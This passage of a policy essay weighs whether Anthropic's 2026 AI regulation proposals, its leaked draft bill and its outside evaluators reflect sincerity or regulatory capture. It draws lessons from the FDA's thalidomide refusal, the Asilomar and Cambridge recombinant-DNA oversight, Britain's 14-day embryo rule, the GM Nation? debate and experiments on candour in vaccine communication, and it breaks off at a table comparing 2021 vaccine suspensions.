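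He noted that earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and critics made the same accusations within days. Mollie Hemingway, editor of the conservative magazine *The Federalist*, said that the people spreading alarm wanted control after Trump left office, so that they could censor others and "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). She attributed this motive to everyone on the other side, and it is hard to see what evidence could disprove her claim.

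The conservative commentator Erick Erickson made a more careful case in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accused the companies of wanting to suspend competition law so that they could "form a cartel". Erickson pointed out that Amodei wanted the government present while competitors discussed how fast each would move, and that he had asked for audits but not liability. An audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so it is a small expense for a large company, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. Erickson also noted that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, are major donors to groups that campaign for AI regulation.

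Erickson's best point is about liability, because liability would have cost Anthropic something. His argument about small companies is weaker. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million a year, but only 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, the threshold for the heaviest duties under California's SB 53. A law can exempt start-ups by setting such a threshold. Erickson thought Meta was the most exposed rival, but Meta can easily afford audits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had earlier made a similar charge, comparing Amodei's ideas to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any maker of generic drugs.

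### The charge from the left

Critics on the left mostly wanted AI regulation but did not want AI companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was necessary and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The technology writer Brian Merchant had made a related argument in a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*. In his view, talk of catastrophe worked as advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like one that no business can do without.

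Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote but objected that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argued that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also argued that each of the three steps would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He wrote that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job at the company.

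Karpf went too far in saying that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked governments to impose the first step on every leading company. But the timing of the share sale is a fair test of Anthropic's priorities, and the company went ahead with the sale. It priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and trading began on 19 November. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) called it the largest share sale in history. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reported critics' view that shareholders would now test the company's promise to put safety first.

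The sale is not evidence that the warnings were advertising. Erickson himself mentioned a report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI among the risks to investors. Companies list nearly every risk they can think of, but a warning that alarm about AI may hurt the business fits badly with a plan to profit from that alarm.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the charge with three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, looking for evidence about sincerity rather than more evidence about danger.

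First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also listed people who had given up money or position to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

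Second, company leaders held these views before they had companies. Alexander linked to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei and others debated how to prevent a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and he and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped to get rival organisations to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026.

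Alexander's third argument is that such a plot would be very stupid. This is the weakest of the three, since companies do sometimes adopt stupid plans.

The record from 2013 is strong evidence that Amodei's fear is genuine and that he didn't invent it to sell shares. It doesn't rebut Karpf's argument, which had already granted that Amodei was sincere. A person can fear a danger for thirteen years and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. The survey has a similar limit, because researchers can fear extinction without endorsing Anthropic's plan.

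Both sides can use the same event. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Alexander counted him among those who had probably given up millions of dollars. Erickson stressed that Coxon had worked there for no more than four months, that he had once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, and that a newspaper had published the story 18 minutes before his announcement. These facts suggest that Coxon planned his announcement and belonged to a movement, but they are not evidence that Anthropic wanted its own researcher to attack the company just before it sold shares.

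### The leaked bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

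The angriest critics were people who had long campaigned for AI safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any standard, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and the judge would have to weigh how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced models, so Hashim thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

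Erickson had predicted a federal approval process that would keep smaller competitors out, but Anthropic drafted a bill with no licences and cheap audits, which would do little to exclude anyone. The draft fits much better with another version of the capture charge, the suspicion that a company will ask for regulation and then make sure that it is gentle. Hashim traced the draft's gentleness to Anthropic's recent treatment by the executive branch, which had left the company anxious to protect itself. A company that the government had just labelled a security risk had an honest reason to want judges involved, although the public would still bear the consequences of the resulting rule.

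Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that congressional offices had wanted the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a first draft sets the starting point for bargaining. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim acknowledged that the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape control.

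### What the evaluators could publish

Anthropic also had to set the terms for its evaluators, which would show how much control it was willing to give up. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun to receive employee-level access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff would take part and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

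METR meets the financial standard better than its critics suggest. It took no payment for an assessment it carried out at Anthropic between August and October, and accepted only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Sacks's complaint that METR had ties to Anthropic's investors and staff is harder to dismiss, because few people have the skill to do this work and many of them know one another.

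Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another evaluator, is a more awkward case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use AI, including Claude.

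METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, tested the arrangement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is consistent with both motives, because a company would want to keep such secrets from other developers whether it feared a race or wanted to win one.

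The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely and tell readers that something was missing, which Arthur Andersen never did for Enron's shareholders. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and METR has access because Anthropic grants it. Karpf's comparison with banking is apt here, since bank examiners get their power from the law, which gives them access, and from the government's ability to fine a bank that obstructs them.

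### Amodei's second essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answered part of this in November by outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit internally.

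Amodei also defended Anthropic's commercial success, arguing that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, partly because good candidates choose it for those practices and the companies they turn down then copy the practices. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His argument may be right, but it could justify almost any growth on safety grounds, so outsiders can learn little about Anthropic's motives from its growth. They can learn more from decisions that hurt its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its lead many times, and the lost defence contract is an example that anyone can check.

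### Applying the four tests

| Measure | Cost to its advocate | Experts with nothing to gain | View older than the interest? | Control of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's hormone ban | European farmers lost the hormones too | Most thought the beef safe | Unclear: the veal scandal and the beef surplus came at about the same time | European officials, with WTO judges reviewing them |
| Europe's halt on modified crops | Low for the governments, higher for European seed firms | Most saw no special danger in the approved crops | Probably, for the shoppers who objected | The governments that wanted the halt, with WTO review |
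| Anthropic's military limits | A contract worth up to $200 million and a damaging label | Many doubt that AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Yes, the limits came before the quarrel | Largely Anthropic |
| The plan to pace AI | Small if competitors slow down too | Many share the fear, and fewer have backed this plan | Yes, by about eight years | Evaluators whom Anthropic admits, unless Congress acts |
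| Anthropic's leaked bill | Small, and it would remove stricter state laws | Many safety specialists objected | No sign that it is | Courts, with evaluators whom the companies may pay |

The cost test is hard to apply to the pacing plan. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a cynic can read as admitting a commercial motive. But a sincere person would also want a rule that binds every company, since a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Only the parts Anthropic adopts alone, such as the evaluators and its internal speed limit, provide much evidence of its motives.

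Expert agreement does not show a government's motive either. The experts mostly disagreed with Europe about hormones in beef, yet the trade judges declined to find that Europe had acted in bad faith. A government can make an honest mistake under pressure from frightened voters.

Advocates can change who controls enforcement, though not when they formed a view or who agrees with them. Europe could point to foreign judges who had looked for a disguised trade barrier and found none. Anthropic has nothing equivalent so far, but it could ask Congress to have a public body appoint and pay evaluators and an outside official review the company's redactions. Critics could then judge Anthropic by whether it lobbied for or against those clauses.

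## Independence and public participation

Outside checks can show that a regulator is honest, but people may still refuse to let it overrule them. Precautionary bodies that have kept the right to say no have mostly earned it by building a record of judging products without regard to who would profit, or by giving the people affected by a decision a share in making it.

A reviewer on a fixed salary earns the same whether she approves a drug or refuses it, so it is hard to accuse her of deciding for money. Public participation does more to counter accusations of paternalism, because people are less likely to resent a limit as an official's whim when a panel of their neighbours set it. Participation can also help sooner, since a new body can ask people for their views in its first month but needs years to build a track record.

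Having a say seems to matter in itself, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. However, these students had no history with the experimenter and no reason to suspect a trick.

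### Frances Kelsey's second application

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been popular in West Germany since 1957. Pharmacies there sold it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) notes that because Merrell enclosed glowing reports from Europe, the agency treated the application as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that her supervisors expected "no problems with sleeping pills". Merrell's application was only the second she had reviewed.

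Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the animal studies were thin and that many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the agency's sixty days to object restarted. In February 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb and tingling hands and feet after months on the drug. She asked Merrell to explain, and then asked for evidence that a drug that could damage adults' nerves would not harm a fetus. Merrell had none. Its staff contacted the agency about fifty times to press for approval, at one point because they hoped to have the drug on sale for the Christmas season, when sedatives sold well.

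In November 1961 a German paediatrician connected thalidomide with babies born with missing or malformed limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. Merrell dropped its American application the following March. By then it had given more than two million tablets to over a thousand American doctors for what it called trials, and about 20,000 people had received them. The FDA historian John Swann explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* that the law at the time did not specify how to oversee such testing.

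Kelsey asked Merrell a question about thalidomide that the company could not answer, and she refused to accept European sales as an answer. She did not foresee the birth defects. Waiting might have done harm, since thalidomide's great attraction was that an overdose rarely killed, while barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, killed many people. Her refusal would still have been reasonable if the drug had turned out harmless. She could keep refusing because Merrell could complain about her but not shut her out, a protection that evaluators inside AI companies lack. She also had support from colleagues, and UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* credits a handful of them.

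### How the refusal became a public story

For months after the German withdrawal, few Americans had heard of Kelsey. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and in June 1962 his colleagues stripped much of the substance from his reform bill. His staff told *Washington Post* reporter Morton Mintz about Kelsey, the reviewer who had stopped thalidomide. The *Post* ran Mintz's article on its front page on 15 July and called her a "heroine" in the headline.

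Soon afterwards the press covered the case of Sherri Finkbine, a children's television presenter in Arizona who had taken thalidomide from Europe while pregnant. She travelled to Sweden for an abortion when an American hospital would not perform one. In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award that FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes as the highest honour open to an American civil servant. In October Congress passed a strengthened version of Kefauver's bill with no votes against it.

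Kefauver's staff had a strong reason to publicise Kelsey's refusal, but the story only partly matched the law. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The law's new controls on testing would have curbed Merrell's handouts of the drug.

### Reputation as a source of power

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance has been the main source of its power. The agency has far fewer scientists than the companies it regulates and cannot check everything they do. But if companies expect it to catch violations, and expect doctors, reporters and investors to take its side, they will follow even its informal advice. Legislators will also hesitate to weaken an agency that voters credit with keeping them safe.

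Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, opens with an armed Brazilian soldier stopping Kirk Raab, then a young drug salesman, from crossing an airstrip. Raab, who later became president of the biotechnology company Genentech, compared the FDA to the soldier. But much of the agency's power doesn't depend on threats. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a former FDA employee who writes as learninghealthadam was most impressed by what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to shape how everyone else thinks about a subject. For example, drug researchers around the world now divide clinical trials into three phases that the FDA wrote into its rules after 1962.

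Carpenter also treats reputation as a limit on the agency. Officials who depend on a reputation for vigilance have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from approving a drug slowly, which fits the complaints about the drug lag. The review in *Reason* describes the same history as regulators entrenching and extending their own power. Henry Miller, the former FDA official who appeared in the advertisement against California's labelling measure, reviewed the book in "Drug Kingpin" in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He admired the scholarship but thought it told him little about what motivates regulators. Both reviewers have long criticized the agency or its size, but their doubts are fair, because a reputation is what people believe about an agency, and officials can protect it at patients' expense.

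Carpenter said in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public believed the agency generally "gets it right". Fewer people believe that now. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of people who trusted the FDA at least a fair amount to make accurate recommendations fell from 65% in June 2023 to 53% about eighteen months later, according to NewsNation's *Public confidence in US health agencies declines, survey says*. KFF put trust in the agency at 51% in 2026.

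Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania show a later fall. Confidence in the FDA and two other federal health agencies was 74% to 76% in 2024, 67% in 2025 and 60% to 62% in early 2026 (summarised in Partnership to End Addiction, 2026). Americans had not lost faith in medicine as a whole, however. Medical Economics (2026) reported that by August confidence in the agencies was 59% to 61%, while 87% of Americans still had confidence in their own doctor, almost exactly as many as two years earlier.

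The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) places the decline in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary, but KFF's figures suggest that some of it came earlier. People seem to distinguish the agencies' staff from the politicians above them. In Annenberg's February survey, about two-thirds of Americans had confidence in the agencies' career scientists, and about four in ten had confidence in Kennedy. In another poll, KFF found that only 36% had at least some confidence in the FDA's independence. These polls measure trust, not whether people think the FDA should have the right to keep a drug off the market, so its legitimacy may have held up better than trust in it.

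### The scientists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke it.

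In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions rose with the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4.

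Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Other critics thought the danger was imaginary. James Watson, who had signed the letter in 1974, came to regret it. On the evidence since then, he was closer to the truth about safety, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years.

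The scientists made a sacrifice by pausing, which was good evidence that their concern was real. Kennedy's objection holds despite that evidence, because a biologist can be honest about the risk and still have no right to accept it on behalf of the people who live next to the laboratory.

### The Cambridge review board

The neighbours soon raised the matter themselves, after a local weekly reported Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Current Opinion*, from Science for the People, a magazine run by scientists critical of the research, describes two council hearings that drew overflow audiences. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, warned that the researchers might create a monster. In July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up a review board of residents.

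Cambridge Day reports that seven residents met twice a week for four months and operated like a jury. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, and none had done biological research. *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, in *The Harvard Crimson*, reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

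The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The ordinance that the Cambridge City Council (1977) adopted in February required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. The National Library of Medicine notes that the committees overseeing the research also had to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, who would probably be the first people infected by anything that escaped. The council had split 5 to 4 over the moratorium, but it adopted almost all of the board's recommendations without a dissenting vote, with Vellucci voting in favor.

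The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that both George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the panel. The city also continued its oversight, and its biohazards committee toured Harvard's new $600,000 laboratory in October 1978 (Chira, 1978, *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*).

The board judged whether the work was safe, a narrower question than whether anyone should be doing it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) had complained that nobody at Harvard had debated the ethics of creating new forms of life, and called for a national debate and several years of research at a single isolated site. Cambridge Day says the scientists in favour had the more polished argument. The seven panel members heard seventy-five hours of evidence, which gave them a good chance to judge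 the arguments on substance, but they could still have been wrong.

### Britain's 14-day limit

Britain used both methods to consider whether scientists should study human embryos, a question that safety data could not answer. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory, was born in England in 1978. Treatment left spare embryos that scientists wanted to study, and the government set up an inquiry in 1982. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018) describes how officials looked for an "outside chairman" and chose the philosopher Mary Warnock. Doctors and scientists were a minority on her committee. She argued that outside scrutiny would protect researchers too, because the public would know that "no nameless horrors" were happening in laboratories.

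The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) points out that it never published this evidence or explained how it had used it. Some people believed that an embryo was a person from fertilisation and that all research on it was wrong. Others wanted research to continue for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive. The committee looked for a limit between these positions and considered day 5, when an embryo begins implanting in the womb, and day 11, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, proposed day 14, when a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. After that point an embryo can no longer split into twins.

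Three members refused to endorse any research on embryos. Outside the committee, people on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, arguing that nothing morally important separates a 13-day embryo from a 15-day one. They also complained that Warnock had avoided asking when a person begins. Cavaliere replies that they misunderstood the committee's task, which was to keep public trust by finding a rule that people with incompatible beliefs could live under. Her reply seems right, but a compromise still needs people to accept it, and most legislators did not accept this one at first.

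The committee recommended in July 1984 that Parliament allow embryo research only under licence and only up to the fourteenth day, with an independent statutory body to control it. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the committee wanted substantial lay membership on that body. Most members of both Houses who spoke in the first debates opposed any embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, describe how the MP Enoch Powell's bill to ban it passed a Commons vote by 238 to 66 in February 1985. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time.

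Scientists then campaigned for embryo research for five years, stressing preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which tests an IVF embryo for inherited disease before doctors place it in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political fight pushed researchers to develop the technique. A London team announced the first pregnancies five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, when MPs backed research up to 14 days by 364 to 193. The promise of healthy children probably did as much to win that vote as the committee's compromise.

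The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and keeps them in a minority among its other members. A comparison with the United States suggests that the regulator mattered. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the limit to a US government report of 1979. But the board behind that report lapsed the following year, Congress created no equivalent of the HFEA, and Americans kept fighting over whether to fund embryo research.

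For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams reached 12 to 13 days and stopped. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* explains that the HFEA concluded in 2024 that the law should allow research up to 28 days, with scientists justifying each extension case by case. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, accused the authority of ignoring its own earlier consultation, in which most respondents opposed loosening the rules. Respondents to such consultations are self-selected, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion. The group's other complaint, that the authority has become an advocate, is stronger, because a regulator that campaigns to loosen its own rules puts its record of independence at risk. Right To Life UK's *HFEA propose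 removal of 14-day limit for experimenting on human embryos* quotes a parliamentary committee that worried in 2005 that the authority had "crossed the boundary from regulation to advocacy".

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a legal maximum of 30 days, with the HFEA setting an enforceable limit for each project. It had consulted more than 200 people. Thompson had already stressed that only Parliament could make the change. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) reports that 129 people from 21 groups joined community discussions and about 100 others attended six sessions with specialists. Most wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to put it, and the organisers did not ask them to vote. The public helped shape the safeguards, but the 30-day figure came from the council's working group.

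Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, made a sharper criticism in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argued that the participants learned about the benefits of longer embryo research from scientists, who stand to gain most from it and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She suspects the 14-day rule was only ever symbolic, since it banned something nobody could do. Her suspicion will look better founded if Parliament extends the limit as soon as it begins to restrict research.

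### Britain's debate on modified crops

In 2003 the British government tried public participation on a much larger scale, but it did not settle the matter. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected humans. *The origins of the debate* links public doubts about GM crops to that disaster and describes the government as anxious to regain trust. The government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, with hundreds of local meetings and a website, and promised to take the public's views into account.

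The debate's organisers reported in September that people wanted caution, more trials and proof of benefits "to society (not just for producers)". They also found widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes their finding that many people thought the debate "was only a camouflage" for a decision ministers had already taken.

The independent evaluators then questioned the result. The official report had put opposition at more than four in five, but the evaluators' own figures were 36% against, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to *Debates on GM criticised*, press coverage reposted by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so people with strong views were more likely to take part. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes a separate face-to-face survey of 1,363 people, in which 85% thought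 too little was known about long-term health effects and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food.

In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and turned down GM beet and oilseed rape after farm trials found that growing them harmed wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents could say that ministers had ignored the public, while supporters could say that a self-selected crowd had kept a useful crop from being grown.

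### What differed

Whether the answer was binding does not explain the difference. Warnock's committee, like the participants in GM Nation?, could only advise, and Parliament came close to rejecting its advice. An open question does not explain it either, since the British public in 2003 gave a moderate answer like Cambridge's, asking for more tests and firm rules.

Cambridge chose a small board of people with no stake in the research and required them to study the evidence. Both sides could respect the board's work even where they disliked its conclusion. In Britain, GM Nation? gathered whoever turned up and ended before the government published the results of its farm trials, and the two sides argued about who had taken part.

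Mistrust also preceded the 2003 GM debate. In the experiment by Lind and his colleagues, students valued having a say even when it changed nothing, but a public that already suspects a trick may see an invitation to take part as part of the trick. Cambridge and the embryo law each set up a body to enforce the conditions, but the GM debate did not, although most people wanted an independent regulator. The commission that had first proposed the debate closed in 2005.

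The technologies also offered different benefits. Embryo research offered infertile couples a chance to have children, and families with inherited disease a chance to have healthy ones. GM crops mainly offered savings to farmers and sales to seed companies, so even a fairer debate might not have made shoppers want them.

These explanations overlap, and three cases are too few to separate them. In both successes the researchers were allowed to proceed, which should limit confidence in public participation. Nobody knows whether Harvard would have accepted a refusal from seven residents as calmly as it accepted a manual and a few inspections. The FDA has been able to refuse powerful companies for decades, mainly because of its reputation for independent judgement.

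## Admitting uncertainty and limiting restrictions

A new regulator can't wait decades to build a reputation like the FDA's, but from its first day it can decide how much uncertainty to admit and how much to restrict. Critics have fewer grounds for attack if it says what it doesn't know, restricts only what it must, and sets a date to review the restrictions. Few people will see a ten-day halt to one product as a power grab. Officials who say at the outset that the danger may be small have not raised a false alarm if it turns out to be.

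Admitting uncertainty and limiting restrictions both have drawbacks early on, because a frank warning puts some people off and a narrow rule fails to prevent some harm. The benefits come later and are less certain.

Suppose a health agency knows that a new vaccine has a rare side effect. If it says so, uptake drops by 5 percentage points. If it keeps quiet, uptake holds unless a newspaper finds out, in which case uptake drops by 10 points for this vaccine and 10 for the next one. Silence therefore costs 20 points multiplied by the chance of discovery, and candour is the better policy if that chance is above one in four. A minister who will have left office before the next vaccine counts only the first 10 points, so her threshold is one in two. (The agency may also owe people the truth whatever the sums say.)

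### Experiments on candour

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested the early part of this trade-off on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, with predictions fixed in advance. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read specific ones that disclosed either its good or its bad features. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more attractive.

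Michael Bang Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that the hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so officials can still address it, whereas people who suspect a cover-up stop listening. He also expects trust to help in the next vaccination campaign or epidemic. That is plausible, but the experiments measured reactions to a message and did not follow participants into a later crisis.

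Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, came closer to testing it. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. In one version, the official said the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. In the other, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure. All participants then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was nearer 40% effective.

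Before the bad news, the two groups were equally willing to get vaccinated and trusted the official equally, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered either measure. Afterwards both measures fell in both groups, but they fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident version. The resulting gap in trust was clear, while the gap in willingness was smaller and could be due to chance. Forty per cent was outside the cautious official's range too, so people seem to have forgiven an error more readily when the official had warned them that one was possible.

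Openness doesn't seem to put off doubters either. The Communication Initiative describes a British trial from April 2021 in which 2,928 adults read different messages about COVID-19 vaccines. A persuasive message called the vaccines safe and effective, while a balanced one set out benefits, side effects and unknowns and treated vaccination as a personal choice. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative views of vaccination found it slightly more so.

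Officials can lose trust by overstating uncertainty, as well as by understating it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page said there was no link, which is what the research shows. The new one said that studies had not ruled out a link. In an experiment with 2,989 American adults, some read the old text, some read the new text and a control group read neither. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that readers of the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the agency less. CIDRAP's *Words matter* adds that the effect was similar whatever the reader's party.

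It is less clear than Petersen assumes that trust then changes what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment that raised trust in science, with an average rating of 5.0 in one group and 4.3 in the other. The more trusting group was no more willing to keep its distance from others or wash its hands, and slightly less willing to get vaccinated. A boost that lasts a few minutes is a poor substitute for years of good conduct by an agency, so the result doesn't refute the long-term argument, but nobody has demonstrated that argument either.

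### Three vaccine suspensions

In the spring of 2021, doctors reported rare but sometimes fatal blood clots in people who had received the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. When regulators halted vaccinations, critics immediately objected that people would die of the virus while officials investigated, and that the halt would frighten people away from every vaccine. Three halts of different lengths allow a rough comparison.

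| | United States | Most European countries that paused | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Johnson & Johnson | AstraZeneca | AstraZeneca |
| Length | Ten days, 13–23 April | About a week in mid-March | From 11 March, permanent from 14 April |
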